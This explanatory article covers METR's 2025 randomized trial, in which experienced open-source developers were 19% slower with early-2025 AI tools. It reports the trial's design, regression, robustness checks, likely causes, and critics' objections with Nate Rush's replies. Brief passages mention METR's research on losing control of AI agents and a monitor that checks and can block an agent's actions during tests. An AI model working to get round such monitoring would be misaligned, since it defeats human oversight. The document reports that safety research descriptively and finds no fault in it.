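# Nate Rush and METR's randomized trial of AI tools and developer productivity

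## Nate Rush, METR and the question the trial was built to answer

In a randomized trial that ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools than when they could not. Afterwards, they believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%. Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues reported both figures in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They ran the trial at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The sixteen developers who took part had worked on their software for an average of five years. Their main AI tool was Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 19% figure applies only to that generation of models, which far stronger ones have since replaced.

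### Rush's career and his part in the trial

Before working in AI evaluation, Rush was a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. He worked there on consensus algorithms, the procedures by which many separate computers agree on one shared record. He then founded and ran Mito, a company that built Python tools for large US banks. METR's current page on him, *Nate Rush*, lists him as chief technology officer, while an older version lists him as a member of technical staff. He was still doing research there in the autumn of 2026. METR's *Notes* include a September 27 piece by Rush and four colleagues on a monitor that checks an AI agent's actions one at a time during tests and can block them.

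The trial paper credits Becker and Rush equally and states that they "designed, implemented, and led the project". Beth Barnes, METR's founder, gave feedback and guidance, and David Rein worked on the writing and framing. Becker's background is in academic economics, according to METR's *Joel Becker*. He has since left to run a company called Qally's, according to AI Engineer's speaker page *Joel Becker*.

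Rush may also have a connection to one of the code projects in the trial. The project, mito-ds/mito, has the same name as his old company, and its developer supplied 24 of the 246 tasks. Becker and colleagues name the project and say they recruited partly through their professional networks. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so the result does not depend on this one, but the possible connection matters to anyone checking how the sample was recruited.

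Rush co-wrote two other METR papers published in 2025. One introduced HCAST, a collection of software tasks that METR timed people on so that it could compare AI systems with them. The other, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used those tasks to work out METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate. Rush led two of that paper's checks on whether its results held for more realistic work, one of which bears on the later trial. METR compared how long five recent jobs from one of its own code projects took the project's maintainers and skilled outside contractors. The contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long. One small bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than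 those predicted from the maintainers' times.

Five jobs is a very small sample, but a gap of that size is hard to ignore. If a test compares AI with capable programmers who are new to the code, a good score doesn't show how much the same AI can help someone who has maintained that code for years.

### Why METR times programmers

According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project that Barnes founded inside the Alignment Research Center, and took its current name in 2023. The name stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR says it studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It wants to give early warning because it thinks events could move too quickly for people to respond once the danger is obvious.

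Programmers' speed matters here because programmers build AI. If AI tools make the engineers at an AI company faster, the next model arrives sooner, and that model may make them faster again. The first half of this loop is called AI R&D acceleration, meaning how much AI systems speed up AI research and development. In its recruitment notice for the early-2025 trial, METR said a particular reason for the work was to learn when models might speed up AI research so much that the loop would greatly accelerate progress. It also listed relevance to AI research as a desirable feature in a participant's code project.

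Coding speed is only one input to AI research, though. Researchers also need computing power for experiments and people who can judge which experiments are worth running, so a change in coding speed does not translate directly into a change in the pace of AI progress.

The notice also argued that developers' speed can measure a wider range of AI ability than benchmarks can. Benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI models, mostly use artificial problems that are marked automatically. They quickly stop distinguishing between models, because a model that makes any progress on a task is not far from one that does it almost perfectly. By contrast, even a weak model can save a developer a few minutes, and METR thought in 2025 that even very strong models were some way from replacing developers altogether.

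METR has continued to study the question. Its *Updates* list a review, dated November 5, 2026, of Anthropic's writing on the risks from automated R&D. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new tests of the abilities that matter for accelerating AI R&D. A METR study from the same month found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

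METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it accepts free use of their models. By contrast, two of the best-known earlier studies of AI and coding speed came from companies testing their own tools.

### Trials, issues and AI editors

A randomized trial assigns a treatment by chance, so the treated and untreated groups should be alike on average in everything else, including skill and the difficulty of the work. A difference in outcome larger than luck would produce must then come from the treatment. Most trials randomize people, but the early-2025 trial randomized tasks, so each developer did some with AI and some without.

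Those pieces of work are called issues. An open-source project keeps its code in a public repository, and an issue describes something that needs doing there, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. One issue in the trial concerned a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it counted the extra exclamation marks as additional sentences. A developer who has fixed such a bug submits a pull request, a proposal to change the project's code. Another contributor then usually reviews it by reading and testing the code and checking that it follows the project's style. The reviewer may ask for changes before the code is added to the project. In large, mature projects this review can be demanding, and code that merely works often does not pass.

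In early 2025, developers commonly got AI help in two ways. They could open a chatbot such as ChatGPT in a web browser, describe the problem and copy the answer back, or they could use an AI code editor such as Cursor. Cursor is a modified version of Visual Studio Code, the most widely used code editor, and it puts the AI next to the code. In chat mode, the developer asks questions and gets answers, much as in a browser. In agent mode, the model can use tools to search the project, edit files, run commands and try to fix its own errors without constant direction. The developer then sees the proposed changes highlighted and accepts or rejects them. Cursor's autocomplete also suggests the next stretch of code as the developer types.

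### What the earlier studies left open

Before 2025, nearly all the published evidence on AI and coding pointed to a speedup. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues reported what they believed was the first controlled experiment on the subject with professional developers. In May and June 2022 they recruited 95 freelancers and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the developer types. Everyone had to write the same toy web server in JavaScript. The program only had to read a request as a string of text and return the correct reply, without handling real network traffic. The clock stopped when the code passed twelve automatic tests, which the participants could see, and faster work earned more money.

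Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, a 56% reduction in completion time. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of repeated studies, ran from 21% to 89%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, but the result may not apply to other software work. Becker and colleagues object that a basic web server is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the code that language models were trained on. Participants also didn't have to understand a large existing program or satisfy a reviewer. Peng and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft or at GitHub, which makes Copilot, acknowledged that they had studied neither collaboration on large projects nor the quality of the code. Their participants underestimated Copilot's benefit, guessing that it brought a productivity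 gain of 35%, which looks odd next to the later trial.

In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues at Google tried a more realistic task. They had 96 of the company's engineers add a message-logging service to existing code, a job that covered ten files and 474 lines inside Google's internal systems. The engineers had to edit build files and tests as well as the program itself. Those with three of Google's AI features switched on were about 21% faster after adjustment for other factors, though the researchers called the confidence interval large. The work was much closer to an engineer's normal job than writing a toy server, but it was still a single task set by the researchers, in code the engineers had not seen before. An assistant that can read and write quickly ought to help most with unfamiliar code. Paradis and colleagues also warned against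 assuming that the effect would hold for other tools or at other times.

A third group of studies left developers to their ordinary work. The largest, by Cui and colleagues, pooled three field experiments with 4,867 developers and found that those with access to Copilot produced 26% more pull requests. But a developer can submit one afternoon's work as one pull request or as three, and AI may well change that habit, since it makes small, separate changes easy to write up. The count could then rise without any increase in useful work, so the 26% may be a real gain, but the count alone can't establish that. Other field studies used lines of code or the number of saved changes, which have the same weakness because AI often writes longer code that does no more.

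Some of the evidence was good, but taken together it did not answer METR's question. Becker and Rush tried to meet four requirements in a single study.

METR's researchers needed to test current models. Copilot in 2022 ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. Becker and colleagues compared six earlier studies and found none that had clearly used a model as capable as GPT-4, which was well behind the best models by mid-2025. The researchers also needed real tasks that a project wanted done and would review, including untidy ones that an experimenter wouldn't think to set.

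The developers had to be experienced, both as programmers and with the particular code they were working on. Peng and colleagues found signs that less experienced programmers gained more from Copilot, although that estimate fell just short of statistical significance, and research on other kinds of work tends to show the same pattern. An average over a mixed group could therefore hide that experts gained little or nothing. Experts matter most for AI R&D acceleration because the people who build leading AI systems are mostly skilled engineers working in code they know.

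Last, the outcome had to be fixed before randomization. In the early-2025 trial, each developer listed the issues before they were randomly assigned to allow AI or not. The trial measured how long each issue took, so splitting the work into more pull requests or writing longer code could not improve the result. The amount of work done on an issue could still vary, because a developer could do a more elaborate job when AI made it easy.

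In Becker and Rush's own comparison of seven studies, only their trial meets all four requirements. But they chose the requirements, and did not include sample size. It is hard to find people who have spent years on a large open-source project and will let random assignment determine how they work on it. METR paid $150 an hour and retained sixteen such developers, while Cui and colleagues had thousands of participants.

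## How the trial was run and how the 19% was calculated

### Finding the developers

Becker and Rush needed people who already knew a large project well. They searched their professional networks, Reddit forums for Python and machine learning, and GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. On GitHub they looked at the 250 most popular projects and others tagged as AI-related, and emailed contributors who had made at least five commits (saved changes) in the previous three months. Fifty-one developers filled in a survey, and METR narrowed them down to about 20 who had a long record on their project and time to take part. Several dropped out early. METR also stopped collecting work from three developers, two because their projects had paused and one for widespread cheating, and left their issues out of the results.

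The sixteen developers who remained had made an average of 1,500 commits over five years to projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and GHC, the main compiler for the Haskell programming language.

METR paid the developers by the hour. Becker and colleagues considered a bonus for each finished issue but worried that developers would split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards to collect it. Hourly pay gave developers no reason to hurry, but this was equally true with and without AI.

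The researchers recruited through their own networks, which makes the sample less representative. The Mito project, which may be linked to Rush, supplied 13 AI-allowed and 11 AI-disallowed issues. METR has since published the times for every issue, so readers can repeat the calculation without the Mito issues.

### From a to-do list to a coin flip

Each developer first listed at least ten real issues to work on in their project, totaling 20 to 40 hours. METR asked for issues of two hours or less where possible and told developers to break up larger ones. About half of the issues were not in the project's own records, but all of them were changes the developer wanted to make anyway.

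Next, the developer forecast how long each issue would take without AI and how long it would take with the best possible use of AI. They made both forecasts before learning which condition the issue would be assigned to, so the assignment could not influence them. METR could therefore use the no-AI forecast to measure the issue's difficulty, and the gap between the two forecasts to measure how much the developer expected AI to help.

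For most issues, METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed. Developers completed 136 AI-allowed issues and 110 AI-disallowed ones. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. METR had assigned 25 early issues using a different scheme, which it abandoned because the developers' lists were too short for it. Excluding those issues gives a slowdown of 20%.

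METR randomly assigned issues rather than people. If it had given AI to eight developers and withheld it from the other eight, a couple of unusually fast programmers in one group could have decided the result.

The coin flip determined only whether the developer was allowed to use AI. On AI-allowed issues, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. On AI-disallowed issues, they had to avoid all generative AI, including language-model autocomplete, but could still use search engines. In about 16% of the 44 usable screen recordings of AI-allowed work that METR examined, the developer never prompted a model. The 19% is therefore the effect of being allowed to use AI, averaged over issues where developers used it heavily, lightly or not at all. Counting only the issues where they chose to use AI would have biased the comparison, because developers presumably turn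 to AI for particular kinds of work.

### Doing the work and timing it

Before starting, each developer had a 30-minute call with METR. The developers had to show that they could prompt Cursor's agent to edit a file in their own project, accept the change and undo it. They then worked on their issues in any order. They usually recorded their screens, which let METR check that they followed the rules and see how they spent their time.

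Finished issues went through the project's usual review, which discouraged developers from saving time by submitting worse code. If a reviewer sent the code back, the time spent fixing it counted too.

Developers reported how long they actively worked up to the pull request and how long they actively worked on fixes afterwards. Someone who waited three days for a review and then spent 20 minutes on changes would record 20 minutes for the fixes. The trial's outcome is the sum of the two times. It leaves out the reviewer's time and any later work to maintain the code, so the trial could miss extra work that AI-written code creates for other people.

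### The regression

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression, an equation that relates how long an issue took to whether AI was allowed and how hard the issue had looked beforehand:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the total time the developer spent on the issue. AI equals 1 if the issue was AI-allowed and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and δ describes how closely actual times follow that forecast. The constant α sets the baseline, and ε covers everything else that affects how long an issue takes. β is the average difference in log time between AI-allowed and AI-disallowed issues with the same forecast.

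The logarithms are there because some issues took minutes and others took many hours. An effect of "ten minutes" would mean something very different for each, whereas a percentage can apply to both. On a log scale, a fixed percentage becomes a fixed distance, and a few very long issues have less power over the result. To turn β back into a percentage change in completion time, S, one calculates:

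S = exp(β) − 1

Working backwards from the published result gives β ≈ 0.174, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) of about 0.079. Since exp(0.174) is 1.19, AI-allowed issues took 19% longer. The 95% confidence interval for β extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.019 to 0.329. Exponentiating both ends gives 1.02 and 1.39, or the +2% to +39% that METR (2026) reports. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, ran the same regression on METR's public data and got 18.8%, with a standard error of 0.080.

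### Why the raw figure is 34%

Dividing the average AI-allowed time by the average AI-disallowed time gives a much larger slowdown of 34%. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to chance in the random assignment. Developers had forecast that, without AI, the issues later assigned to the AI-allowed group would take 116 minutes on average, compared with 106 minutes for the others. A gap of that size can easily arise by chance, but it means the AI-allowed issues would probably have taken longer even without AI. The regression compares issues with the same forecast, which removes most of this difference in expected time.

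That explanation is right but incomplete. The regression also replaces average times with average log times, which lowers the figure as well. Lijo separated the two changes:

| Measure | Ignoring forecasts | Adjusting for forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of average times (total hours) | +33.7% | +24.0% |
| Average of log times (typical issue) | +23.0% | +18.8% |

Adjusting for difficulty lowers the figure from 34% to 24%, and measuring the typical issue instead of total hours lowers it from 24% to 19%. The second step matters because times were more spread out when AI was allowed, with more very long issues that add a lot to the total. Converting β to S gives the effect on average time only if ε varies equally in both conditions, and in METR's data it varied somewhat more when AI was allowed. So AI slowed the typical issue by about 19% and raised total hours by about 24%. Someone planning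 a team's workload would care more about the 24%, and Lijo recommends reporting that kind of figure.

Neither figure measures how often AI helped. Nobody did the same issue twice, so no one can know how long a particular AI-allowed issue would have taken without AI. Using only the spread of times in each condition, Lijo calculates that AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of issues. An average slowdown is compatible with AI saving time on most issues and losing a lot of time on the rest.

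### What people expected

The developers expected AI to save them time and still believed afterwards that it had. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. For an issue that takes 100 minutes without AI, their answers and the measured effect work out as follows:

| | Change in completion time | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
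| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' post hoc estimate | −20% | 80 |
| Measured effect | +19% | 119 |

The experts knew the trial's design, the projects and how much experience the developers had with AI tools. METR offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate answer and about a third of them up to $100.

The developers' forecast is better supported than their post hoc estimate. The forecast comes from 246 pairs of estimates, which averaged about 112 minutes without AI and 85 with it. The post hoc estimate comes from a single survey question about the study as a whole, and Becker and colleagues weighted each developer's answer by the number of issues that developer had completed. Exit interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last issue, so some developers were probably relying on faded memories.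 But poor memory can't explain why the forecasts were wrong in the same direction.

The developers' forecasts tracked actual times fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 for AI-allowed issues and 0.59 for AI-disallowed ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also had some idea of where AI would be useful. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on issues where the developers expected AI to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. But the developers overestimated the benefit so much that they expected AI to save them time when it slowed them down overall.

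### Checking the number

The developers timed themselves, so they may have counted their time differently when using AI. To check, METR repeated the calculation using the length of the screen recordings instead of the reported times. It found a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from self-reports on the same issues. Misreporting is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, although the recordings also include time when developers were at the computer but doing something else.

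Reviewers had not looked at 27 issues when the study ended, so these had no final time. Becker and colleagues filled in the average time for post-review fixes in the same condition, which was 15 minutes with AI allowed and 9 without. They then tried extreme values, assigning an hour of fixes to the unreviewed issues in one condition and none to those in the other, and then the reverse. This gave slowdowns of 14% and 23%.

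Unfinished work could bias the estimate more. If developers gave up on hard issues when they couldn't use AI, the remaining AI-disallowed issues would be easier, and AI would look slower than it was. Developers failed to complete seven AI-disallowed issues and six AI-allowed ones that they had committed to. Among developers who completed everything they had committed to, the slowdown was still 21%. Developers also deliberately abandoned another 24 issues, most often because the work had turned out to be too hard. METR reviewed these by hand and asked the developers, who said that the AI rule had not influenced them. That is reassuring, but 24 is a large number compared with the 246 issues counted, and the check relies on developers knowing their own motives.

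METR found that developers had used AI in 3 of 54 labelled recordings of AI-disallowed work, at least once apparently by accident. Using AI when it is disallowed and not using it when it is allowed both make the two conditions more alike, which would normally shrink the measured effect. If the labelled recordings are typical, and if being allowed to use AI makes no difference unless the developer prompts a model, actually using AI would slow developers down by about 25%. This figure is rough because METR labelled shorter recordings first, and because developers had AI autocomplete running on most AI-allowed issues even when they prompted nothing.

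Becker and colleagues also tried changing the regression by removing the forecast, replacing it with the forecast of the time with AI, or adding a separate baseline for each developer. All of these versions showed a slowdown.

Developers chose the order of their work after they knew which issues allowed AI, and none of the checks accounts for this. If a developer did the AI-disallowed issues while fresh and left the AI-allowed ones for the evening, AI would look slower than it is, and assigning the issues at random doesn't prevent this. Rush, posting on the discussion site Hacker News as narush, called this a valid concern and said METR had no evidence either way on whether it had happened. A future trial could avoid the problem by also randomizing the order, but the work would then be less like a normal day.

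### Are sixteen developers enough?

The trial's 246 issues came from only sixteen developers, one of whom completed 28 issues and another two. Issues from the same developer may have similar results if that developer is unusually good with AI or works on a project where AI does badly. In that case, the 246 issues carry less information than 246 independent measurements would.

The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors by developer, which allows the noise in one person's issues to be correlated. In the first version of the paper, Becker and colleagues instead used the simplest standard errors, which treat the noise in every issue as independent and equally large. In the revised version, they let the amount of noise differ between issues by default and report several alternatives, including clustering.

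In that version, Becker and colleagues argue that clustering isn't necessarily required, because METR flipped a coin for each issue and did not pick the developers at random from a larger population. The number of coin flips matters most for judging whether AI slowed these sixteen people on this kind of work. Clustering becomes appropriate if one treats the sixteen as a random sample of experienced open-source developers to draw conclusions about the rest.

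The clustered results matter because most readers want the broader conclusion. Becker and colleagues report that clustering gives an interval similar to the published one. They also tried a two-stage bootstrap, which repeatedly draws sixteen developers at random from the original group, allowing repeats, then draws issues for each and recalculates the effect. This gave a somewhat wider interval.

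Lijo also used a method designed for small numbers of people, which recalculates the effect while leaving out one developer at a time. It gives an interval from −0.2% to +41.6%, which just includes zero. In Lijo's simulated trials with sixteen workers, the method's 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time, compared with 91% for a bootstrap that redrew whole workers. In *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a teaching page based on METR's data, Reinhart (2025) has students fit a hierarchical model instead, in which each developer has their own baseline speed and possibly their own response to AI.

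The objection therefore somewhat weakens the claim that AI slowed down developers like these in general, since a true effect of about zero remains possible. It barely weakens the claim that AI fell short of expectations, because the 24% saving that the developers forecast lies far outside both the published interval and Lijo's wider one. More careful statistics can't show whether the sixteen developers were typical, because that depends on who heard about the trial and who agreed to join.

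A researcher planning a similar trial would still want more people and more issues. Lijo estimates that a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a slowdown only if the slowdown is about 25% or more. By the same arithmetic, the chance is roughly 60% if the true slowdown is 19%. Detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 issues and proportionally more developers. At two hours an issue and $150 an hour, the developers' time alone would cost about $400,000, compared with roughly $74,000 for the 246 issues in the early-2025 trial.

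## Why the developers were slower: explanations, objections and Rush's replies

Random assignment shows that allowing AI lengthened the work, but it doesn't show why. To look for causes, Becker and colleagues listed 21 features of the trial that might have produced the slowdown. They checked them against screen recordings, surveys, interviews and comparisons between groups of issues, and sorted them as follows:

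| Verdict | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Likely (5) | Over-optimism about AI; familiarity with the project; large and complex codebases; unreliable AI output; unwritten project knowledge |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; untypical issues; AI widening the scope of issues; order of work; who agreed to take part; trading speed for ease; weak first pull requests; unskilled use of AI tools; waiting for AI; untried ways of getting better output |
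| Unlikely (6) | Unfamiliar code editor; cheating or too little AI use; unfinished issues; the measure of time; the choice of regression; outdated models |

The researchers call this analysis speculative. The trial was barely large enough to detect an average effect across all 246 issues, and each subgroup has fewer. Anyone who compares many subgroups will also find some differences by chance. METR did not randomly assign developers to familiar or unfamiliar work, so a difference between those groups could have some other cause.

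### Where the time went

METR had people watch 128 screen recordings totaling 143 hours and label what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds. The researchers then dropped recordings with cheating, long technical faults or a length that differed from the developer's reported time by more than 20%. That left 74 recordings totaling 84 hours.

When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for the AI. They also spent time writing prompts, and somewhat more time with nothing happening on the screen.

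For an issue that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, those shares come to about 11 minutes of reviewing and 5 of waiting. Together that is roughly 16 of the extra 19 minutes, and any coding time that AI saved increases the time left to explain. Prompting, idle time and failed attempts probably account for much of the rest. The shares are rough, partly because many developers didn't record the small changes they made after a review.

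Some participants thought distraction was part of the problem. Quentin Anthony, who worked on gpt-neox, a library for training language models, was faster with AI. He suggests that people spend 30 minutes scrolling through social media while "waiting" for a 30-second answer, in a passage quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* Ruben Bloom, another participant, said this habit had cancelled out many of his own gains from AI, but that he had been more conscientious during the trial. Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, said the screen recording kept him focused because he knew someone might watch. Distraction may therefore slow developers more in ordinary work than it did in the trial.

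### The five likely causes

Developers could choose not to use AI, so anyone who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped. Becker and colleagues infer that developers used it too much because they overrated it. One developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then undid all the changes and wrote the solution by hand. Anthony told the newsletter Engineering Enablement that he avoids this by giving a model about ten minutes. He said someone who has already lost half an hour is tempted to spend another half hour hoping the model will succeed.

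Over-optimism can explain why developers kept using AI when it slowed them down, but not the slowdown itself, which the other four causes may help explain.

Of the proposed explanations, the developers' familiarity with their projects has the best statistical support. For about half of the issues, developers rated beforehand their experience with that type of task and how much they would need to look things up. AI slowed them more on issues where they had a lot of experience or expected to need little reference material. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence. Developers' accounts also fit this explanation. One who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a developer saves or shares changes, thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said an AI agent could not outdo the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of the code.

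Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, finds familiarity the most convincing of the paper's explanations. He adds that nearly all the projects METR named were libraries or compilers, which need better code than, say, a start-up's prototype dashboard because other programs depend on them.

The evidence that the projects' size and age slowed developers is weaker. The projects averaged about ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code. The median was roughly 350,000 lines, and the average is higher partly because one project, stdlib, has 8 million. The evidence for size comes from developers' comments and from the contrast with earlier studies that used small, new programs. One developer reported that AI made strange changes elsewhere in the code, which took time to find and remove. Another linked failed edits to the size of the file.

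Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor's AI generated, a figure that covers the thirteen whose subscriptions METR provided. A rejected change still took time to request and usually to read or test. All the developers also said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three quarters read every line. These projects had strict reviews, but much of this checking would be unnecessary on a throwaway program.

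The last likely cause is that AI tools lack knowledge that maintainers have never written down. One developer said that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older data, and that the model lacked this context, which was very hard to explain in a prompt. Denicola had a similar problem when he asked Cursor's agent to write many tests for jsdom. Neighboring folders contained plenty of examples, but the agent's tests did not follow simple conventions such as linking to the bug that each test covered. He eventually refined his prompt enough to get three or four good tests in a row, but then the output went wrong again and he had to start a new session.

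These causes overlap. A developer who has spent five years on a mature project knows it well, including many things that nobody has written down. The trial had no comparison group of equally skilled developers working on unfamiliar or new code, so it can't show how much each cause contributed to the 19% slowdown.

### The learning-curve objection

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, responded to Becker and colleagues with a different explanation. He thought that people need much more practice than they expect before they benefit greatly from AI tools. Nine of the sixteen developers (56%) had never used Cursor before the trial, and Willison argued that AI slowed them down because they were still learning to work with it. He pointed out that one of the developers who gained most from AI also had the most experience with Cursor.

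Rush replied on Hacker News with five points:

1. Some earlier studies found a speedup among developers with similar or less experience of their AI tools, so inexperience doesn't explain why this trial's result was different.
2. More than 90% of the developers had reasonable experience of prompting language models. Before the result was known, prompting was the only skill that most outside reviewers had worried about. Most developers also already used Visual Studio Code, on which Cursor is based.
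3. Developers with a great deal of AI experience might have become worse at programming without it, which would make AI look more useful than it is.
4. METR told the expert forecasters about the developers' experience, and they still predicted a large speedup.
5. There may be skills that people pick up only after hundreds of hours, and the trial says little about those.

Rush's third point implies that any study of this kind can overstate AI's benefit if heavy AI use makes developers slower without it. Suppose a developer needs 100 minutes for an issue without AI and 119 with it. After a year of heavy AI use, the same developer might still need 119 minutes with AI but 130 without. A trial would then find that AI cuts completion time by 8%, although the developer is no faster with AI than before. Posting as narush, Rush also said that a study of people with no AI experience may underestimate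 the benefit, because they are still learning the tools. He regarded the effects on novices and on heavy users as separate questions, both worth studying.

His first and fourth points are weaker. The earlier studies mostly used simpler or more self-contained tasks, where skill with AI may matter less than it does in a large codebase. The forecasts show that experts did not expect a long learning curve, but they were wrong about the result and could have been wrong about this too. A statistics adviser to the paper, commenting on a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, said the experts had been told that only 25% of the developers had used Cursor, when the true figure was 44%.

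The trial's data give more direct evidence on whether developers were slow because they were new to Cursor. Those who had used it before had a similar slowdown to those who hadn't. The slowdown also stayed about the same when Becker and colleagues excluded up to the first eight issues each developer worked on with AI allowed, and it did not clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of using Cursor. Fourteen of the sixteen developers rated themselves average or better with Cursor by the end, the adviser added, and METR's staff thought from the recordings that they used it reasonably well. Denicola had little experience with AI agents before the trial, but he too doubted that this explained much of the slowdown, because he didn't find agent mode hard to learn.

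The original paper had data from only one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, and that developer was faster with AI. Many readers took this as support for Willison's theory. The Pragmatic Engineer identifies the developer as Anthony and puts the speedup at 38%, though it warns that one person is a very small sample. Goedecke mentions in a footnote that the developer with the most Cursor experience was faster.

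These accounts need correcting. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI slowed this developer down, and including their issues changes the estimated effect for developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience from a speedup of about 25% to roughly zero. Becker and colleagues kept the original chart and explained the correction in a footnote, so it is easy to miss. The Pragmatic Engineer also says that 44% of the developers had never used Cursor, but 44% is the share who had used it.

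With the correction, the trial offers no good evidence on whether developers become faster after 50 hours, because the group contains just two people, with opposite results.

A stronger version of the objection concerns setup. Learning to use an AI agent well includes preparing the project for it, for example by writing down the project's conventions in a file that the agent reads every time. A commenter on Zvi's post argued that timing each issue discouraged developers from doing this. Two participants' accounts fit that argument. Denicola wrote no such file for jsdom because he didn't think it would be worth the effort for nine AI-allowed issues, and Bloom said he had been too lazy to write stored instructions that would have prevented many repeated mistakes. A developer who expected to use an agent every day for a year would have more reason to spend an afternoon on setup. A trial that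 followed developers for longer and counted the setup time could show whether it was worthwhile.

### What one developer's result can show

The Decoder (2025) reported that Anthony cut his completion time by 38% with AI and was one of four developers who were faster with it. He attributed his result to choosing suitable tasks. He used AI to write tests and understand unfamiliar code, but not for low-level code that runs on graphics chips, which he thought the models wrote badly. In his view, the general slowdown came from using AI for the wrong tasks and had little to do with the developers' skill. Choosing tasks carefully is sensible advice, and it fits the finding that AI did better on issues where developers expected it to help most. But the project he worked on supplied only ten issues, five in each condition, so his 38% is very uncertain.

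Bloom's result shows how large that uncertainty can be. METR's researchers gave him an interval of −200% to +40% for his own speedup, where negative numbers mean that AI made him slower. If the percentages refer to completion time, he might have taken three times as long with AI, or 40% less time, so he could not tell whether AI had helped him. Developers timing their own work would have the same problem unless they recorded far more issues than most people did in the trial.

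### Overuse, scope and ease

The developers knew they were in a study of AI, and several said this sometimes led them to use it when it wasn't productive. In a survey, METR asked whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it or used it as much as possible. In a chart caption, METR writes that developers who experimented or used AI as much as possible were slowed down more, but in the paper's main text it reports no clear effect. The groups are small enough that the difference could easily be due to chance. Anthony said he had used AI about as much as usual, but overuse by others may have added to the slowdown.

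AI-allowed issues may also have taken longer because developers did more on each one. For each hour they had forecast an issue would take without AI, developers wrote 47% more code when AI was allowed. A difference at least that large would appear by chance about 16% of the time if AI had no effect, and the length of code is as unreliable a measure here as in the earlier field studies. If this explanation were right, developers who said AI had widened the scope of their work should have slowed down more than the others. They slowed down less, though they were judging their own work from memory. If AI-allowed issues did get bigger, the 19% slowdown overstates the loss of productivity.

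Developers may also have accepted a slower method because it was easier. After the trial, 69% of them kept using Cursor. Some said working with AI took less effort, although at least one noticed no difference. Denicola found that getting an agent to write repetitive tests was more fun than writing them himself, but he didn't think it was faster. Goedecke uses AI to get something done when he is too tired to program well, and he doesn't mind then if it is slower than his normal pace.

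The ease of working with AI may also help explain why the developers misjudged its effect. Anthony thinks people remember how enjoyable it was to solve a bug with AI and forget how long it took. Goedecke suggests that time seems to pass faster when the work is less demanding. Both ideas are plausible, but the trial didn't test them.

### Rush's view and the limits of the result

Rush thought it was a mistake to settle on one appealing cause. "My guess: there is no one factor", he wrote, adding that at least five seemed likely and that METR couldn't rule out at least nine more. The current version of the paper lists ten in that second group. Willison agreed that focusing on a single factor was a shallow way to read the study, but admitted that he couldn't resist singling out the developers' deep knowledge of their own code.

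Rush made the same argument about a blog post that attributed the slowdown to unwritten project knowledge. He liked the post but suggested a less catchy title that limited the claim to early-2025 AI and experienced open-source developers and described unwritten knowledge as one specific factor.

Becker and colleagues list six conclusions that readers should not draw from the trial:

- AI does not speed up many or most software developers.
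- AI does not speed up people in other kinds of work.
- AI will not speed up these same developers on these same projects in the near future.
- Nobody could have found a way to get a speedup from the existing models in this setting.
- Developers with much more AI experience would not be faster with it.
- AI did not speed up these developers on any of their tasks.

The kind of work tested also limits how far the result applies. The issues were smaller than the developers' usual tasks, and the trial left out other parts of a maintainer's work, such as reviewing code and discussing designs. Bloom said he had held back large, open-ended projects because they were hard to describe as issues, though he thought AI might have helped more with those.

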